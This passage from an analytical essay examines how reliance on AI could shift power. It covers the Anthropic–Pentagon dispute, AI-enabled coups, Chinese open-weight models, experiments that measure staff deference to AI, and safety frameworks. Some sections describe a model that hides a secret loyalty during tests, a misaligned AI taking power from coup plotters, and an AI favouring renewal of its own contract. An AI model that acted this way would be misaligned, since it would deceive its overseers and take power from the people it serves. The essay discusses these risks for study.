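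The ruling accepts that a developer can influence what its model does, which nobody disputed. It doesn't establish that Anthropic secretly altered Claude or used it to steer military decisions, and the majority gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case concerned national security. A month earlier, the Northern District of California had reached the opposite result under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), calling the government's record "slim". It found that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse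 (2026) expects the court to agree.

By Emerson's definition, neither side showed much power over the other. Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms, because the Pentagon was able to remove Claude, and the Pentagon could not make Anthropic drop them. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, but Anthropic still refused and kept operating. The view that the state gains the power therefore fails here, at least so far. The dispute also followed the course Emerson expected of unbalanced relations, which he thought were unstable because using an advantage gives the weaker party a reason to look elsewhere. A supplier that wants lasting influence does better to avoid such a confrontation.

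Any solution shifts power to someone. Letting the Pentagon remove every restriction would prevent a developer from blocking a lawful operation, but also from blocking an illegal order from whoever controlled the Pentagon.

### Seizing power, or waiting for it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine that second danger in *AI-enabled coups*. They argue that once AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning, a small group or even one person could use it to seize power in a country, even an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

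*AI-enabled coups* notes in its summary that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model would hide during tests and act on after the army had adopted it. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

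Writers on slow dependence, such as Oberman and Kulveit, worry about some of the same systems but would look for different signs of trouble.

| | Open seizure | Slow dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | AI systems that answer to one person, or that only a few people may use or inspect | Work that nobody can do without the AI |
| Decisive moment | The day that armed forces and offices obey the plotters | Possibly none, or the point at which leaving costs more than people will pay |
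| Who gains | The plotters | Whoever can steer the AI, or no one |
| Remedy | Rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, wider access to the best models | Trained staff, other suppliers, regular practice at working without the AI |

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help with both secret loyalties and dependence, because a plotter would have to corrupt more than one model and a ministry could switch to another provider. Audits for secret loyalties would do much less to reduce dependence, since a model could pass them all and still be impossible to replace.

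#### How dependence could prepare a coup

A ministry that replaces its staff with AI to save money also removes the people who might have refused an illegal order. Suppose a president wants to stop payments to regions that voted for the opposition. Twelve officials handle the payments, and each has an independent 20% chance of leaking the order. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 93\%.$$

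If one official and an AI model now do all the work, the chance that someone refuses or raises the alarm falls to 20%, unless the model itself does so. Nobody was planning a coup when the other eleven officials retired, and giving each one's work to the model may have been a sensible way to save money.

Dependence on the same model would also make its loyalty more valuable to whoever it secretly served. A corrupted model used by the army, the tax office and the courts could act in all of them on the same day, whereas the damage would be limited if only one department used it. People who relied on the model for information might be slow to learn what was happening.

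#### How dependence could make one unnecessary

A faction that controlled the advice reaching every ministry might get much of what it wanted without breaking a law or stopping elections. It could favour its friends in contracts and appointments whenever two candidates were about equally good. The world in which the AI's side wins every budget decision is an extreme case of this.

AI advice seems much too weak to achieve the rest of what coup plotters usually want. It influenced analysts a great deal when several answers were defensible, but whether to cancel an election or arrest the opposition is not a close call. Ministers have strong views on such questions and would notice the recommendation. Such influence suits a patient person who wants many small favours, but a leader who expects to lose office next year would still need force. That leader could use people's dependence on the AI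 to prepare for it.

People who use an AI to seize power might lose that power to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observed that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter thought an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it to carry out the seizure and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. On this argument, the plotters could lose everything to the AI within days.

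### Chinese models on American servers

Two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report in November 2026 that treats dependence itself as the danger. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. These models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The committees' Republican chairmen compare them to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

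*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The foreword to the report that gave this warning (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says that replacing the models "can take months of work", though it adds that the stakes are higher with AI and that modified copies of a model are far harder to trace than equipment. The food delivery company DoorDash estimated six months, but *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) notes that this was for a single model embedded in a larger system. Six months is about as long as the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. The longer estimate rests mainly on the comparison with Huawei, but it could prove right for a model that has spread, renamed and modified, into thousands of products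 whose owners don't know its origin.

Six months is still long enough to matter if a supplier can cause problems in the meantime, but it's hard to see how a supplier of open weights could. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. According to IANS, Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Alibaba can't switch these copies off, raise their price or change their behaviour overnight. In Emerson's theory, Alibaba would have power over Airbnb only if Airbnb depended on its continued goodwill, and Airbnb hardly does, even though it depends on Qwen.

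China's government could also gain power over such users by withholding future models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced systems. A company that expected free upgrades every few months would then have to pay, switch to another developer or fall behind. This threat is real but weak as long as the company's old copy keeps working and other developers offer similar models.

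The second way is to shape the model before anyone downloads it. The chairmen say that a company which adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that ordinary tests may miss differences in behaviour. If a model favoured Chinese suppliers in close comparisons, for example, every copy would have the same bias, and Beijing would not need to give any later order. However, whoever put the bias there could not adjust it when circumstances changed, and an American company that found it could try to train it out. The chairmen's concern is stronger for models that write code or advise officials than for a support assistant, whose hidden behaviour would have few political consequences.

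### Does competition keep dependence low?

Competition can limit much of this power. When six companies sell models of similar quality, a customer who dislikes one can move to another, and Emerson's theory implies that none of the companies has much power. Open weights go further, because a customer can keep a working copy of a model even if its developer closes or changes sides. Americans who worry about Chinese models and foreigners who worry about American ones could both protect themselves this way.

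Other suppliers protect a customer only if the customer can switch to them in time. The finance ministry may have six suppliers to choose from and still need nine months to connect a new one. During those months it depends on its current supplier almost as much as if there were no others. It could shorten the wait by keeping its records in a format that any model can read and by giving a second supplier a small part of the work each year. Both cost money, and a ministry under pressure to save may cut them first.

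A larger problem is that the alternatives may give the same advice. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing and use similar methods to make them give answers people approve of. Some also learn from one another's models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities. If leanings are copied along with abilities, a company that switches from an American model to a Chinese one may still get advice with the same slant. Researchers would need to measure how far models share leanings, since similar training could still leave them with quite different preferences between nearly equal options.

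The ministries in the earlier example share a model that moves about 80 major decisions a year towards central government. If they bought from six rival companies instead, and each model were as likely to favour local government as central, all six would lean the same way only about 3% of the time, and many of their effects would offset one another. But if similar training made each model 90% likely to favour central government, all six would favour it 53% of the time, and most of the 80 decisions would still go in that direction. The six models would then have much the same effect as copies of a single model.

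Agreement between rival models is a concern when competent people would disagree about the choice. But six models may recommend the same flood barrier because it is the best one, just as six competent engineers might.

If all six models shared a lean, that would also affect who gains power. Competition would have reduced the developers' power, because each ministry could leave its supplier and so no developer could dictate terms to it. But competition would not have reduced AI's influence on what the government does. Nobody would control that influence until someone learned to use it, as the road builder did after finding out what the council's AI favoured. A lobbyist who learned to use the shared lean would gain an advantage in every ministry without controlling any supplier.

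## What evidence would show that AI is gaining power this way?

Suppose two housing departments use the same AI to recommend whether to approve or refuse each repair grant application, and it is right 96% of the time. Caseworkers in both departments follow 95% of its correct recommendations. In the first department they also follow 90% of its mistakes, while in the second they follow only 20%. Yet the overall rates of agreement with the AI are close, at about 95% and 92%. A manager who saw only those figures could easily miss that the first department, unlike the second, barely checks the AI's work.

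Good advice and growing control would both lead people to use an AI heavily and agree with it often. Evidence helps to separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. For the manager, who wants to know whether her caseworkers have stopped checking,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not checking})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{checking})}.$$

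If she starts with odds of 1 to 4, seeing a caseworker agree with the AI once more multiplies them by 0.948/0.92, or about 1.03, so they barely change. Seeing a caseworker follow a recommendation she knows is wrong multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which makes them slightly better than even. A second such case, if independent of the first, raises them to about 5 to 1.

Even if a department has stopped checking the AI's advice, it may only be saving effort because the advice is good. To show that the AI is gaining power, researchers would also need to know what its advice leads to and whether people could do without it.

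### Following a lean that is random or wrong

The manager can create the informative cases herself. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A housing department could take 50 old applications that have a clear answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them in with the week's real work. Nobody would lose a grant, because the department has already decided the old applications. For applications with two defensible answers, the department could randomise which answer the AI favours, as in the trial with the farming cooperative.

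People sometimes have a good reason to follow a wrong recommendation. If a proper check takes an hour and the AI is wrong in one case out of 25, a caseworker who approves a $300 window repair unchecked may be using their time well. The department should therefore plant mistakes in both cheap and expensive applications. If caseworkers accepted wrong recommendations as often for a $30,000 roof as for a window, saving time would be a much weaker excuse. If they caught nearly all the mistakes in expensive applications, that would be evidence against the worry, however many they missed in cheap ones.

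### Leans that add up

An AI has little influence over where a government is heading if its preferences push different decisions in different directions. To test whether a model consistently favours central government, researchers could collect 200 close decisions from different departments and have the model choose between the two options in each, swapping their order in case it favours whichever comes first. People who haven't seen the model's choices would then label the option that gives more power to central government. A model with no preference for central government would pick that option about 100 times. Chance alone rarely moves the count by more than 14, so a count of 140 would be very unlikely to be due to luck.

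The effect on government depends on how far people follow the model. If $f$ is the flip rate and $s$ is the share of close decisions in which the model leans towards central government, then

$$\text{net shift} = f\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With a flip rate of 0.3 and a share of 0.7, the shift is 0.06, so central government wins six more of every 100 close decisions than it would if the model's leans were evenly split.

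A consistent lean might be correct, since central government may have been the better choice in most of the 200 cases. To check this, researchers should have experts decide the same cases without AI. If the experts also chose central government 68% of the time, the model's lean would only match ordinary expert opinion. Researchers should also name the patterns they are looking for in advance, because if they tested 40 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% standard, about two would be expected to appear significant by chance. Leans that cancelled out, or that matched those of independent experts, would be evidence against a drift caused by AI.

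### Decisions people would take back

An AI that helps people get what they want should leave them with decisions they still support after careful thought. Six months after a batch of grants, the department could give caseworkers some of their own cases to decide again without AI, with the names removed. They would have an hour for each case and would see the best argument for every option, including any the AI left out. Researchers would count how many decisions the caseworkers reversed.

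People also regret decisions they made alone, so the sample should include some decisions that caseworkers made without the AI. Researchers should also disguise the cases, because people tend to defend choices they recognise as their own. If caseworkers reversed 12% of the decisions they had made with the AI and 20% of those they had made without it, the AI would seem to have helped them act on their own judgment.

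This test fails if the AI has changed the values that people use when they reflect, as the council's AI did with roads. Suppose 70% of caseworkers used to put the most urgent repairs first. Their AI opens every summary with the cost per household, and a year later only 40% put urgency first. The rest now want to repair as many homes as possible. When researchers ask them to reflect, nearly all the caseworkers endorse the year's decisions, because the decisions fit their new priorities. An AI that changed their priorities more might have scored even better.

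Judging the decisions by the old priorities wouldn't solve this, because the caseworkers may have learned that a few urgent repairs were using up money that could have dried out hundreds of damp homes.

Randomising what the AI emphasises would help separate its influence from what caseworkers learn on the job. Half of the department's offices, chosen at random, could get summaries that open with the cost, while the other half get the same facts but with the urgency first. Suppose that after a year, 40% of caseworkers in the cost offices put urgency first, compared with 75% in the urgency offices. With enough offices, chance could not explain a gap that large, so the order of the summary must have produced most of it. If both groups had reached similar priorities, they would more likely have learned something from the work itself.

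The offices could then swap versions. If the gap closed, the caseworkers were still open to the other view. If it remained, the first version had a lasting influence on them. Neither result would show which priority is right. Although many tenants and voters will also have been asking an AI, they have a better claim than caseworkers to decide that.

### Taking the AI away

A department could pick ten of its forty offices at random and have them work without the AI for four weeks. Reviewers who didn't know which offices had lost it would then look for mistakes.

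Losing any useful tool causes trouble, so the study has to separate inconvenience from lost ability. Suppose caseworkers spotted 80% of ineligible applications before they had the AI. If they spot 60% in the first week without it and 78% in the fourth, they were out of practice. If they still spot only 60% after four weeks, they may have lost the skill, or the people who had it may have left. The offices should also return to the smaller workload they had before the AI, because caseworkers can't check twice as many applications equally well.

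A quick return to 80% would be good evidence against dependence, even if the caseworkers complained throughout. The campaign to keep GPT-4o showed that people minded losing the model, but it didn't show what they could do without it.

### Advice that favours the AI or its maker

Researchers could give an AI pairs of bids for a software contract, one under the name of its own developer and one under a rival's, and then swap the names. Each bid appears under both names, so differences in quality cancel out. If the bid with the developer's name won 60% of the time instead of 50%, the name would account for the extra 10 percentage points.

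The AI may have learned from its training text that its developer is reliable, and a sensible buyer would also consider reliability. The test should therefore include models from other companies. If all the models favoured the same company, its reputation would be a likely explanation, but reputation would explain much less if each model favoured its own developer.

In a similar test, the department could ask the AI whether to renew its own contract, then ask it the same question about another AI with an identical record. If the AI judged itself equally or more harshly, that would count against the worry. If it judged itself more favorably, that would not prove that it wants to survive, because its developer could have trained it to promote the product, deliberately or by accident. The favorable judgment would still matter if managers followed the advice, because the AI would then be influencing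 whether the department keeps it.

### Why asking people is not enough

Surveys would be much cheaper than any of these studies, but caseworkers can only guess what they would have done without the AI. The cooperative trial suggests that people guess badly, since its analysts rarely mentioned their agent when they explained their choices.

Ratings of trust can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected subjective measures alongside behaviour. They point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice. Caseworkers may also give the ratings they know their manager hopes to hear.

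People are still the best source on some questions, such as whether they feel free to refuse a recommendation. A department could test how well they judge the AI's influence by asking them how many of their last 100 decisions the AI changed and comparing their answers with the result of an experiment.

### An experiment with staff

One design would measure both the AI's influence on decisions and what happens to people's own judgment. Most experiments on advice ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and only four of those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed showed it from the start. A housing department could compare the two methods by asking some staff for an answer first and showing others the AI's advice from the start.

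Software would assign each application at random, with equal probability, to one of two procedures. In the first, the caseworker would record a decision, see the AI's recommendation, and then make a final decision. In the second, the caseworker would see the recommendation from the start. Reviewers who can't see the recommendations would judge which answers were correct, and the department would repeat the exercise a year later.

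Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and, in the first round, the caseworkers' first answers match its recommendation in 70% of cases. When they see the recommendation from the beginning, their decisions match it in 85% of cases, so seeing it raises agreement by 15 points. If final decisions in the heads group match it in 76% of cases, writing down an answer first removes 9 of those 15 points, so this simple step would work as a safeguard.

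The second round could turn out in several ways.

| | First answers that match the AI | Decisions that match when advice comes first | First answers that are correct | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 70% | 85% | 80% | Starting point |
| A year later: no change | 70% | 85% | 80% | Steady influence |
| A year later: smaller gap | 70% | 74% | 80% | Staff follow the AI less |
| A year later: larger gap | 70% | 95% | 80% | Staff defer more but can still judge alone |
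| A year later: better first answers | 80% | 88% | 90% | Staff have learned from the AI |
| A year later: closer but no better | 80% | 88% | 80% | Staff have picked up the AI's habits, including its mistakes |
| A year later: worse first answers | 64% | 95% | 70% | Staff are losing the ability to judge alone |

A shrinking gap can be misleading. In both rows where first answers match the AI 80% of the time, the gap has fallen from 15 points to 8, and a careless reader might conclude that the AI's influence had halved. In fact the caseworkers' own answers have moved towards the AI's, and only the reviewers' judgments show whether that is an improvement. When every answer is either approve or refuse, the share of cases in which the caseworker and the AI are both wrong is

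$$\frac{1 + m - a - r}{2},$$

where $m$ is how often they match, $a$ is how often the AI is right and $r$ is how often the caseworker is right. This share was 2.5% in the first round. It is still 2.5% if the staff have learned, but 7.5% if they have only grown more like the AI.

Caseworkers might enter anything as a first answer because they know the AI's recommendation will follow. To prevent this, the department could choose a tenth of the heads cases at random after the caseworker has answered, withhold the recommendation, and make the first answer final. It should also use the same version of the AI in both rounds, or at least run both versions on the same set of applications, because an update alone could change the agreement rate. New eligibility rules could also change the rate, so a second department that doesn't use the AI would be a valuable comparison.

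With 1,000 applications in each group, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the change in the gap over the year would have a margin of about 5 points. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a rise from 15 to 25 points, but not one from 15 to 18. The true margins would be wider if a few caseworkers decided most of the applications.

### What developers and regulators test now

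AI companies test new models for some kinds of influence. The closest official threshold is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google's AI laboratory handles severe risks. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

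Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and classes it as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm. But a ministry could gradually become unable to replace a helpful assistant without anyone using it that way. The same edition introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, none of which covers manipulation. One concerns models that could undermine human control by understanding their situation and getting around basic oversight, but an AI adviser that people willingly follow wouldn't need to evade oversight.

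The framework also cites the slower harm from manipulation as a reason not to require more expensive protection against theft of the model. That is sensible for theft, since society would have time to respond. But slowness is less reassuring when people come to depend on AI, because they can lose the skills they would need to respond.

Google DeepMind (2026) nevertheless describes a method that shares some features with the studies above. Researchers randomly assign people to a source without AI or to one of two versions of an AI set to steer them, one more explicitly than the other. They measure people's attitudes before and after the experiment, and then what people do. One such study, with 10,101 participants, covered public policy, finance and health. It had the randomised comparison without AI that the cooperative trial lacked, but a study built around one intervention can't show how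 reliance grows over a year.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that the company's Frontier Safety Framework looks at the harm that results from manipulation, such as economic loss or damage to democracy. Someone who relied completely on good advice would suffer no such harm, so the framework would not detect their loss of a fallback. The company has kept testing for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes outside testing. But an independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment.

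The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Its definition of loss of control doesn't cover dependence, such as that of a ministry that could shut down its model at any moment but couldn't write a budget without it.

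Slow dependence is therefore not one of the four systemic risks. But developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a developer could assess dependence under the code if it judged the risk serious enough. The code leaves much of that judgment to the company that sells the model.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published as a beta in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political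 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others concerned. One review, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion. There is a reasonable case for the change, because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and for what, and rules about use can address that directly. But such rules don't measure how persuasive a model is before millions of people have it, and they do little when users simply come to rely on an assistant.

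The framework may change again. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's reasons, which did not involve persuasion, were that one model might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks and that another had carried out a break-in during testing.

None of these three sets of rules has a threshold for dependence that builds slowly. Moon and Boudreaux see the same gap in AI testing generally, which covers what models can do and whether they are safe but not how they change human decision-making. RAND plans agency audits to help fill this gap. Organisations that use AI would have to take part, because tests done before a model's release can't show how hard it will be for them to replace.
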